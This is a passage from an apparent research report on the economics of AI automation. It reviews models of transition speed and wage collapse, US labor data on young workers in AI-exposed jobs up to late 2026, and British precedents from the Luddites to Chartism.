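A firm that replaces workers when the queue is long makes everyone else in it wait longer, but doesn't pay for the delay. Levy Yeyati estimates that one more displaced worker at the peak of the slow transition costs other workers the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. If the worker were displaced five years later, the cost would be 0.46 years. A firm could therefore profit from automating at the peak even when society would gain more if it waited. Doubling retraining capacity would reduce the cost at the peak to 0.31 years.

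Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, reach a similar conclusion from a different problem: displaced workers cannot borrow enough to get through the transition. Suppose automation costs a group of workers $100 each today and brings each of them $130 in ten years. A firm that can borrow at 2 percent a year values the later gain at about $107, so it automates. A worker who is behind on the rent and would borrow at 10 percent values it at about $50, so the workers would turn the deal down even though they receive all of the gains.

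This makes slower automation more efficient in Beraja and Zorzi's model, even if the government does not care about inequality. Without intervention, automation takes 20 years to get halfway to its final level. The best policy stretches this to 47 years and raises welfare by about 4 percent. Loans or income support for displaced workers would address the cause more directly, but Beraja and Zorzi find that slowing automation still brings important gains when social insurance is generous.

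The 47-year figure is not advice about AI. If automation closes the remaining gap at a steady rate, with a half-life of 20 years, it takes about 66 years to get 90 percent of the way. Levy Yeyati's slow transition reaches that point in 14.6 years. The borrowing problem would also apply to AI, but the best speed could be very different.

### Waiting for a new generation

Workers can also be a source of slow adjustment. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) use census data on men to compare two periods in the United States. After 1900, electricity and assembly lines raised demand for machinists, toolmakers and similar workers. Employment in these occupations grew quickly, and older and younger men moved into them at similar rates. After 1980, computers and communications technology raised demand for scientists, instructors and managers. Relative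 pay in these occupations rose over the next twenty years, but relative employment grew only after 2000, and younger workers accounted for all the growth.

Their explanation is that the computer-related jobs required skills further from those most people already had. Experienced workers could not easily switch, so the economy adjusted only as young people trained for the new jobs. A slow-moving technology would explain the pattern less well, because relative pay would then have risen slowly too.

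In the version of the model that fits the computer era, experienced workers cannot transfer their skills at all, and new workers replace 1 in 36 workers each year. At this rate, replacing half of the workforce takes 25 years. People already working in 1980 could expect about half of the eventual shift in employment to happen after their careers ended. If experienced workers instead supplied 3 percent more labor to the growing occupations for each 1 percent rise in relative pay, the welfare loss from the slow transition would be a third smaller.

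The model describes a delayed gain more than a fall in income, and it covers who moves into growing occupations but not what happens to people whose jobs disappear. Its main practical implication is that helping experienced workers change occupations shortens the transition, since the adjustment speeds up when Adão and colleagues let some older workers retrain. They leave open whether AI will resemble computers or early manufacturing, but they suggest that if few older workers move into the growing occupations soon after a technology arrives, the rest of the transition will probably be slow.

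When a transition is slow, data from its first years can be misleading. The early draft *Technological transitions with skill heterogeneity across generations* argues that simply extrapolating from those data makes a technology look worse for welfare and inequality than it will turn out to be.

### Taxing automation or slowing its invention

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, model the automation of routine work in US offices, shops, factories and transport since the mid-1980s. Each year, 2.7 percent of the affected workers move to other jobs, and new workers who start in unaffected jobs replace another 2 percent. At these rates, half of the original group has left after about 15 years. The income of people who held the affected jobs falls by 12 percent between 1985 and 2000 and recovers by 2025. The recovery is partly a projection, because the wage data behind the model end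 in 2007. It also comes too late for many of the original workers, since someone who was 40 in 1985 would have been 80 in 2025.

Over the whole transition, affected workers lose the equivalent of 1 to 3 percent of their consumption, while everyone else gains 8 percent. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best response would have been a temporary tax on automation technology, which would have shrunk as workers moved to other work. The tax would have started at 7 percent if workers could borrow freely and insure each other, and at up to 16 percent if they could not. It would have turned the affected workers' loss into a small gain and reduced everyone else's gain by 1 to 2 percentage points.

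But in Lehr and Restrepo's model, slowing the technology's progress by 50 percent instead of taxing it lowers average welfare by 0.42 percent. A small tax discourages only the uses of a machine that are barely worthwhile, so little output is lost, and the government can return the revenue to households. Slower invention makes every use of the machine more expensive and raises no revenue. Evidence that a temporary tax would help therefore doesn't show that slower technical progress would. A targeted payment to the affected workers would be better than either, but Lehr and Restrepo think governments can rarely identify those workers cheaply.

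They also study Colombia, where the government chose the speed. In 1990 it planned to remove trade barriers gradually, but it cut tariffs to near their final level within two years. In the model, this speed would have been justified only if about 20 percent of affected workers changed jobs each year, and the evidence suggests the actual rate was about 3 percent. The model's best plan would have left a quarter of the tariff reduction until after 2000. But Colombia's leaders had a reason to hurry that the model leaves out. They feared that firms would not believe in a gradual reform and that opponents would have time to stop it.

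### When wages do not recover

In the models discussed so far, displaced workers or their successors eventually find other well-paid work. This may not happen if AI can do almost everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what would then happen to wages. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can.

In their model, output requires many tasks that differ in complexity. Machines can do all tasks below a rising threshold, and only people can do the rest. Automation raises wages by making human work more productive, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks. With a fixed amount of capital, the first effect is larger at low levels of automation and the second at high levels, so wages rise and then fall. A unit of labor earns more than a unit of capital only as long as:

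capital per worker > share of tasks automated ÷ share of tasks not automated

Once this condition fails, labor and capital become interchangeable and wages drop to the return on capital. Fast enough capital growth can prevent this drop. The table uses Korinek and Suh's equations and starting values, with the starting wage set to 100.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage if capital does not grow | Capital needed to keep the wage at 100, as a multiple of the starting amount |
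|---|---|---|
| 61 percent (start) | 100 | 1.0 |
| 70 percent | 83 | 1.2 |
| 80 percent | 44 | 1.8 |
| 90 percent | 36 | 3.5 |
| 95 percent | 36 | 7.2 |
| 99 percent | 36 | 36 |
| 100 percent | 36 | No amount is enough |

The speed of adoption matters because building factories, power plants and computers takes time. An economy could perhaps increase its capital 3.5 times in forty years, but hardly in three. Wages can therefore fall even if some tasks always remain for people. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also makes this point in a summary of the model.

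If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by a steady percentage each year but never reaches zero, wages can keep rising only if capital grows faster than that percentage. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, capital eventually grows by 18 percent a year. If the human share shrinks faster than this, wages drop to their floor and stay there. Otherwise they grow forever, but not at the same rate:

| Yearly decline in the share of tasks left to people | Long-run wage growth per year |
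|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 percent |
| 9 percent | 18 percent |
| 15 percent | 6 percent |
| More than 18 percent | None, after a collapse |

In the model, slowing automation from 15 to 9 percent a year would triple wage growth, but slowing it further would reduce wage growth. The growth rates are far above any in history because capital in the model earns 50 percent a year before wear and tear, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

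Korinek and Suh also simulate four scenarios. If automation continues at its historical pace, wages grow at about 2 percent a year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation. If full automation takes 5 years, wages collapse after about 3. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but still cannot do many others. Wages collapse at first, then start to grow again around year 9, when capital has caught up, and would return to their old level later. This is the only temporary dip among the four, and it ends much as Engels' pause does in Allen's model.

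Whether a fall in wages is temporary depends on whether enough tasks remain for people and whether capital can catch up. Scarce land or minerals can prevent capital from catching up. When Korinek and Suh assume that such resources account for 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years and lose their premium over capital after 25, even at the historical pace of automation.

Even after full automation, wages could recover if technology kept improving in other ways. They would need to rise 2.8-fold to return to their starting level, which would take about 35 years if general productivity grew by 3 percent a year. Korinek and Suh think AI could speed up research and so raise wages, but their four scenarios do not include this effect.

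Living standards also need not fall permanently if wages do. In the model, one household earns all the wages and owns all the capital, and its total income grows rapidly after full automation. Most real households rely on wages, so their living standards would depend on how widely people owned capital or how much governments redistributed.

*(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) also finds that wages rise before they fall, but gives more weight to the physical world. It divides the economy into intelligence tasks, where AI can expand as fast as computing does, and physical tasks, where equipment and labor grow slowly. AI first raises wages by making workers more productive. As it takes over more intelligence tasks, more people move into physical work such as construction and caregiving, which pushes wages down. *AI May Lift Wages — Then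 Crush Them, Professors Say* (Spirlet, 2025) reports that output keeps rising in the simulation while pay declines. According to Business Insider's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*, Marinescu thinks wage growth may slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks.

If this is right, rising wages in the early years of AI would be weak evidence that workers are safe. Kording and Marinescu recommend slowing automation and investing in physical capital, so that people who leave office work have the equipment to be productive. Robots that could do physical work cheaply would weaken the case for that investment, because extra equipment might then replace workers instead of helping them.

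### How long the dips last

The models measure different things, so the lengths in the table are not competing forecasts of the same event.

| Model | Assumptions | Implied length |
|---|---|---|
| Levy Yeyati, slow | Adoption takes 14.6 years, and up to 2.6 percent of the workforce can retrain each year | Displacement and retraining last about 15 years or more |
| Levy Yeyati, fast | Adoption takes 4.4 years, with the same capacity | Retraining lasts at least 9 years |
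| Lehr and Restrepo | 2.7 percent of affected workers change jobs each year | Income takes about 40 years to recover |
| Adão and colleagues | Experienced workers cannot transfer their skills | New workers replace half of the workforce in 25 years |
| Korinek and Suh, partial automation | AI automates many tasks quickly, but others remain | Wages start to recover around year 9 |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | AI can do every task within 5 or 20 years | Wages do not recover |
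| Kording and Marinescu | AI grows much faster than physical capital | Wages rise, then fall, with no recovery described |

The nine years for the fast transition is a minimum. In that case, 74 percent of displaced workers, or 23.3 percent of the workforce, eventually return to work, which takes 8.9 years at 2.6 percent a year. Faster adoption makes the dip shorter but deeper. Adoption takes 70 percent less time, but retraining time falls by much less, and more than three times as many people never return to work.

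### The cost of delay

Slower adoption postpones the benefits as well as the job losses. In Levy Yeyati's comparison, the slow transition delays productivity gains by an average of about six years. If AI eventually raised productivity by 10 percent, the delay would cost about 60 percent of one year's output, before discounting. He measures benefits only in earnings, so his estimate leaves out the effects of a medical treatment arriving six years late, as well as any harm that releasing an unsafe AI system too hastily might cause. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation on the way to AGI could bring workers significant gains, but that the economy would give up a growing share of its output.

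A later start is also different from a slower transition. If a safety test held back an AI system for three months and firms then adopted it as quickly as before, just as many workers would be displaced just as quickly, three months later. Retraining programs would be equally overwhelmed unless governments used the time to expand them. Levy Yeyati finds that if capacity grows by 5 percent a year, the gain needed to justify the fast transition falls only slightly, from 7.2 to 6.5 percent. Doubling capacity from the start lowers it to 3.4 percent without postponing any benefits, although the model does not include the cost of the extra capacity.

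## What data show about AI, jobs and pay up to late 2026

By late 2026, US statistics showed no broad fall in living standards that economists could trace to AI. Young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs had fallen well behind their employment in other jobs, and pay had grown more slowly in a few occupations. Economists disagree about how much of these changes was due to AI.

The average American worker's hourly pay rose by 3.0 percent over twelve months while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7 percent less than a year earlier (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell, from 4.1 to 4.0 percent, because the labor force (people who are working or looking for work) shrank by about 178,000. Over the year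 it shrank by 1 million.

Analysts disagreed on whether this was good news. One called the report "awesomely strong", since nearly everyone who wanted a job had one, and another called it "shockingly weak". *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) quotes an economist who points out that an aging workforce and lower immigration mean the country needs fewer new jobs to stay at full employment.

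These figures can't show whether AI lowered real pay. They average software developers with waiters, and real pay falls whenever prices outpace wages, whatever the reason. Mass displacement would normally raise unemployment, which was 4.5 percent a year earlier. David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management, quoted in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026), attributes the smaller labor force to aging and to stock gains that let older people retire. He attributes weak pay growth partly to weak unions and to low hiring, which makes it hard to move to a better-paid job.

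The result also depends on the measure. In the productivity statistics, which count benefits and bonuses as well as wages, real hourly pay rose slightly in the year to the third quarter.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known attempt to isolate AI's effect. It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for many US employers, to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure and measures how employment changed between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026.

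| Workers | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6 percent |
| All ages, most exposed group | +4 percent |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2 percent |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11 percent |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10 percent |

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with other young workers' employment (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

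Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Studies of displaced workers start from a layoff, so they would miss this harm. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and showed no similar decline where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would have affected few workers so far. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups. A 19 percent shortfall among that 57 percent amounts to about 1 percent of all jobs in the sample, and growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of it.

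Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. The gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points when they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. The smaller figure would be better if something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, had harmed young graduates. But AI may replace the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, and then the adjustment would remove part of AI's effect.

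Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also much larger in payroll data from ADP's clients (13 percentage points) than in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey (2 points). The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. Part of the difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. Another possible reason is that young people found jobs at firms outside ADP's sample, which contains few very small businesses.

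### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and remote work

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, blame higher interest rates. They found that job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, when the US Federal Reserve had just begun its sharpest series of rate increases in forty years and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the total decline in employment of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT for large companies. Exposed jobs are also common in finance, information and professional services, which Iscenko and Curto Millet consider especially sensitive to the cost of borrowing.

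They add that a general hiring freeze can look like a problem only for young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

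Interest rates explain the start of the decline better than its continuation. The gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their estimate hardly changed, though their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review by three Stanford researchers, notes that after further adjustments, the decline among entry-level workers only becomes noticeable in 2024. By then AI was more capable and more firms were using it.

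A second rival explanation is that firms hired too many people during the pandemic. Young workers in the most exposed jobs had gained 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. Undoing the pandemic boom accounts for roughly 13 of those 30 points. A return to normal would not explain the other 17, which left these workers below their position in 2018 and 2019.

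The economist David Deming suspects that remote work has reduced junior hiring, because it can make junior staff harder to train. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he notes that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT was released. OPB also reports a New York Fed analysis in which remote work helped explain rising unemployment among young graduates, but AI did not. In the ADP data, however, young workers exposed to AI also fell behind in jobs that people cannot do from home.

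Unemployment figures give little support to the view that AI is the main cause of the fall in junior hiring. According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. Unemployment among new graduates was 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. But EPI's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably started the fall in junior hiring, and AI has plausibly added to it since 2024.

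### Firms that use AI and firms that do not

Danish data can show whether the firms that hire fewer young people are the ones using AI, which comparisons between occupations cannot. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and teachers. The latest round, in late 2024, had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived.

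A study of Danish workers found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours up to December 2024, and ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent. It found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. AI use within firms is therefore unlikely to be the reason for the fall.

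The comparison would miss a change that affected both kinds of firms equally, such as employers everywhere postponing hiring because they expected AI to improve. The data also end before AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, came into wide use.

About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the technology had already taken on new tasks because of it, such as checking AI output. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who changed occupation than for other employed workers, but too few users made such a change to raise average earnings. The new tasks are a form of reinstatement, but the study does not show that they could absorb large numbers of displaced workers.

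A study of 41 countries suggests that AI can change whom firms hire without reducing employment. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) used 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records. They used job advertisements to identify firms that had adopted AI, then compared those firms' foreign branches with similar branches of other firms. The junior share of the workforce fell in the adopters' branches relative to the others, but mostly because the number of senior staff grew. A falling junior share is therefore weak evidence that junior workers are losing jobs.

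The newest evidence, on AI agents, is less reassuring. Tsyvinski (2026), *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, measured each listed US firm's exposure to agents by how closely its share price moved with weekly agent use. In the six months after the release of Claude Code 2.0, a programming agent, firms with exposure one standard deviation higher had 4.7 percent lower growth in job postings. The difference was in less senior jobs. Exposure to AI use in general did not predict growth in postings after accounting for exposure to agents.

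If this finding is correct, the Danish results may already be out of date. But share prices reflect investors' expectations as well as what firms do with AI. Fewer job postings also don't necessarily mean fewer jobs, because firms that post fewer openings may be keeping more of their existing staff.

AI could spread quickly as a cheap substitute for labor. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) estimates that the most exposed businesses spent only 3 cents on AI for each dollar of labor spending they replaced. It cautions that total demand for labor could still rise, for example if firms need more people to set up and maintain AI systems.

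### Pay

The evidence is more mixed on pay than on hiring. In the ADP data, base pay followed similar trends in jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, it grew slightly more slowly in the more exposed jobs. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that AI affects most.

Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok of Apollo found a larger effect. Lichtenberg reports that they matched records of how people use the AI model Claude with wages in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percentage points lower in the 11 most exposed occupations than in those with low exposure. Employment did not change significantly. The slowdown was 10.7 points for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, and the highest-paid quarter had no significant loss.

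The exposed group has only 11 occupations, so anything else that held back pay in a few of them could distort the result. Even if the result is accurate, it explains little of the national fall in real pay. The affected workers make up 3.7 percent of the labor force, so if they earn average wages and each lost 6.7 percent, average pay would be about 0.25 percent lower. That loss built up over several years, while real hourly pay fell by 0.7 percent in the last year alone.

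Studies also disagree about starting pay. Research from IESE Business School on 138 million workers found that starting pay fell most for junior staff at firms exposed to AI. The ADP records show no clear link between AI exposure and young recruits' starting pay.

### Who is gaining

Shareholders have gained most visibly from the AI boom. US household wealth rose by about $21 trillion between early 2024 and early 2026, and directly held shares accounted for half of the increase. Ownership of these shares is uneven, according to calculations by Morgan Stanley's economists, whom Lichtenberg cites.

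| Households | Shares owned | Yearly income from work | Shares as a multiple of that income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 percent of earners | $49.8 trillion | $8.3 trillion | 6.0 |
| Bottom 40 percent of earners | $1.7 trillion | $1.8 trillion | 0.9 |

Morgan Stanley estimates that a top-earning household can make up for a 1 percent loss of pay if its shares rise by 4 percent. Its shares are worth six times its yearly pay, so that gain equals 24 percent of a year's pay, enough to replace the lost 1 percent for 24 years. An average household in the bottom 40 percent would need its shares to rise by about 25 percent to get the same protection.

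By this measure, many exposed workers are well protected. Their median pay is $97,000, compared with $46,000 in jobs with low exposure. Young workers in the same occupations, who have had the clearest job losses, mostly are not well protected, because they own little of the shares that have risen in value. Households over 55 own 79 percent of those shares.

Not all of firms' high profits come from AI. Michael Gapen of Morgan Stanley found that profits outside the financial sector reached 15.2 percent of the value firms added in the second quarter of 2026, close to the highest level since the Second World War. Firms had raised prices while their costs barely changed, and Gapen doubts that this can last.

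### Forecasts

Mainstream forecasters expect little change in unemployment in 2027. Carbonaro reports three forecasts, all apparently made before the November jobs figures.

| Forecaster | Average monthly job gains in 2027 | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan | 137,000 or more | About 4.1 percent |
| Philadelphia Fed survey of forecasters | 62,800 | 4.3 percent |
| Congressional Budget Office | 31,000 | 4.5 percent |

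J.P. Morgan's figure was the average gain over the three months to October. With the November report and its revisions, the latest three-month average is only about 47,000.

In a November 2026 outlook quoted by Cameron, Goldman Sachs economists predict that hiring and layoffs will both stay low through 2027, and that AI displacement will have "a larger impact in subsequent years". They add that the full effects may not appear until a recession. In past recessions, employment in routine occupations fell sharply, especially after productivity booms, and did not recover.

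Longer-term forecasts differ widely. In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast this with Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over a decade. Current data don't rule out Amodei's prediction, but employment would have to change much faster than it has so far for it to come true.

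Many economists now think governments should prepare for AI before its effects on jobs are clear. On July 13, 2026, Stanford's Digital Economy Lab published a four-sentence statement, "We Must Act Now". More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The statement warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. It says large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards are both possible, and calls for institutions that steer AI toward complementing people. Because it gives no probabilities, it shows that prominent economists take mass displacement seriously but doesn't show that they expect it.

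### What the start of a broad dip would look like

A recession also reduces employment and pay. The start of a broad dip caused by AI would look different, with several changes happening together while output and profits kept growing:

- Layoffs would rise in exposed occupations, in addition to the fall in hiring.
- The employment gap would spread to workers in their thirties and forties.
- Unemployment would rise faster in exposed occupations than in others.
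- Real pay would fall for a large group of exposed workers, and stay down for a year or more.

Few of these signs are clearly present. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California that layoffs have risen among exposed workers with degrees, but layoffs have not risen in the ADP data. In their own figures, workers aged 26 to 30 in the two most exposed groups are 5 to 9 percentage points behind those in the least exposed group, though not every version of the estimate is statistically clear. The unemployment figures do not show the expected difference, and the evidence on pay conflicts.

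Employers' announcements also suggest a small effect. Cameron reports that employers cited AI as a reason for 121,401 planned job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, about 20 percent of the total, but for only 1,265 in October. Over a full year, the ten-month pace would amount to a little under 0.1 percent of the labor force. Even in Levy Yeyati's slow transition, AI displaces about 1 percent of the workforce in the first year. But announcements are a poor measure, because companies can blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway and don't announce when they decide not to hire.

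Official statistics would probably be late to show a dip. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), a monthly change in payroll employment has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant. If AI removed 50,000 jobs a month, no single report would show it clearly, although the loss would reach 600,000 within a year. The Bureau also revises each month's figure twice over the next two months, and again in an annual check against tax records. In November it raised its figures for August and September by a total of 84,000 jobs, and in December it cut those for September and October by 78,000.

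The unemployment rate has a different weakness, which is that it counts jobless people only if they are looking for work. In October, another 6.0 million Americans wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. A graduate who cannot find work and returns to college may not appear in either figure.

Effects on a particular group take longest to confirm. The monthly household survey covers about 60,000 households, too few to track 23-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI reliably. The larger American Community Survey is more useful for this, but it is annual, and a paper that Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in August 2026 could use its data only up to 2024. Payroll data are available much sooner, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks them as a possible early sign of wider changes. Policymakers who wait for official data to confirm an effect could learn of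 it a year or two late.

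## Economic hardship and political instability in history

Hardship often leads to protest but rarely brings down a political system. Early industrial Britain is the closest precedent for a fall in living standards caused partly by technology. Between 1811 and 1848 the country had machine-breaking, thousands of rural riots and a mass movement for the vote, but no revolution. Germany's democracy, the best-known to collapse in hard times, fell in 1933 after a lost war and a banking crisis.

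### The Luddites

In 1811, knitters around Nottingham began to smash the knitting frames of employers who cut pay or produced shoddy stockings. They claimed to follow a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. In 1812 the movement spread to Yorkshire, where skilled cloth finishers attacked machines that did their work, and to Lancashire, where crowds attacked mills with power looms. The Nottingham knitters objected to how some employers used the knitting frame, which had been invented more than two centuries earlier.

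Many of these workers had also tried legal means. The Yorkshire finishers asked Parliament to enforce old laws that restricted machinery, but Parliament repealed them in 1809. The knitters promoted a bill to regulate their trade, which the House of Lords rejected in 1812. The government made frame-breaking punishable by death and sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813, the authorities in York hanged 17 men, and most of the machine-breaking soon stopped.

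The Luddites won no lasting restriction on machinery. It is hard to say how much of their anger was about technology, because the war with France had closed export markets and bad harvests had made bread expensive.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Technology had a clearer role in the Swing riots, the largest wave of unrest in English history. From August 1830, farm laborers burned haystacks, demanded money and broke threshing machines in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Many landowners and farmers received threatening letters signed in the name of an imaginary avenger, Captain Swing. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers.

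Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, often in notices of farm sales. They added machines listed in farming surveys and compared the locations with riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of parishes without a known machine and 26.1 percent of those with one.

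This comparison could understate the machines' effect if farmers avoided buying them where they feared trouble, or overstate it if machines spread in places prone to unrest for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument for the number of machines. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which grew poorly on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had about as much unrest before 1830 as other parishes, so soil should have affected the riots mainly through the machines. On average, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer known machines and 0.218 fewer riots than one with no heavy soil. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 6.4 extra riots per machine.

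That number is too large to take literally, because the advertisements missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had advertisements that mentioned one. If the advertisements covered about one machine in nine everywhere, each actual machine caused about 0.7 extra riots, still more than twice the average of 0.31 per parish. The poor harvests of the late 1820s could explain part of this effect if they hurt wheat-growing parishes most.

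Even so, nearly three-quarters of the parishes with known machines had no riot. The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns as in the other half, presumably because laborers there could leave for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed most of the common land, on which poor families had kept animals. Caprettini and Voth call these last two results suggestive because the groups were too small for the soil test.

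The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the government commuted most of them. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting then slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted, but the published version leaves this result out. If the result is correct, the rioters held back new technology locally.

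### How the riots helped to pass the Reform Act

The riots also influenced national politics, although few rioters seem to have had that aim. In 1830, at most 3 percent of the English population could vote, and large industrial cities such as Manchester had no members of Parliament. The Whigs, who took office that November, wanted to give these cities seats and extend the vote to more property owners, but the Tories opposed these reforms. After the Whigs' bill passed the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301, the government called an election that was in effect a referendum on reform.

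Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies. After adjusting for earlier Whig support, they found that each nearby riot raised the Whigs' share of a constituency's seats by 0.47 percentage points. The average constituency had 9.4 riots nearby, which implies a gain of 4.4 points. The Whigs' overall share of seats rose from 42.9 to 56.6 percent, so the riots would account for about a third of the increase, though Aidt and Franck put their contribution at about half.

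Other methods give larger effects. When Aidt and Franck compared constituencies that had several riots nearby with similar ones that had one or none, the riots explained roughly three-quarters of the Whigs' gain. They also used travel time from Sevenoaks, the village where the riots began, as an instrument, and found that the riots could explain all of the gain. This estimate is less secure because Sevenoaks is near London, where much political news also originated, although they adjusted for each constituency's links to the capital.

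Two checks suggest that the effect was real. The riots do not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. Riots 50 to 75 kilometers away also made no difference in 1831, so voters seem to have reacted to violence they had seen or heard about from neighbors.

Even after the Whigs won the election, the House of Lords rejected the bill. The prime minister resigned in May 1832, and protests broke out in industrial cities. The bill passed only after the king promised to create enough new lords to outvote its opponents. Aidt and Franck could test only how the riots affected the election, and the Whigs had favored reform long before the riots, so nobody can show that the bill would have failed without the riots.

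Aidt and Franck interpret their results using a theory by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Rulers who fear a revolution could offer the poor money, but the poor know that the payments may stop once the threat has passed. The right to vote is harder to take back, so it is a more credible concession. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report the same pattern in other European countries and in Africa. In 1832, however, the farm laborers who had rioted did not gain the vote, although the electorate grew to between 4 and 6 percent of the population.

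### Chartism and why Britain had no revolution

Workers who were still denied the vote after the 1832 Reform Act formed their own movement. The Chartists, named after the People's Charter of 1838, demanded the vote for all men, a secret ballot and four other reforms. About 1.3 million people signed their petition in 1839, and more than 3 million signed another in 1842. Handloom weavers were among their keenest supporters. The movement tended to grow when trade was bad and shrink when trade recovered.

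Parliament rejected every petition. When armed Chartists marched on Newport in Wales in 1839, soldiers killed about 20 of them. In April 1848, as revolutions spread across Europe, the government stationed troops and volunteer constables across London before a Chartist mass meeting. The meeting ended peacefully. Five of the Charter's six demands eventually became law, but most working men waited decades for the vote.

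Several things probably helped Britain avoid a revolution. Soldiers obeyed orders, poor relief kept many people from starving, and average real wages were growing by the 1840s. The Reform Act had also given much of the middle class a stake in the political system. In Paris in February 1848, by contrast, many members of the largely middle-class National Guard refused to defend the king, who fled. The difference suggests that angry workers were not enough to bring down a government as long as people with property and weapons supported it.

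British politics adapted to the Industrial Revolution, but slowly. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the adjustment took most of a century and passed through Chartism, the labor movement and socialist parties. A country can therefore avoid a revolution and still leave the people who lost out without help for the rest of their working lives.

### The Great Depression and extremist votes

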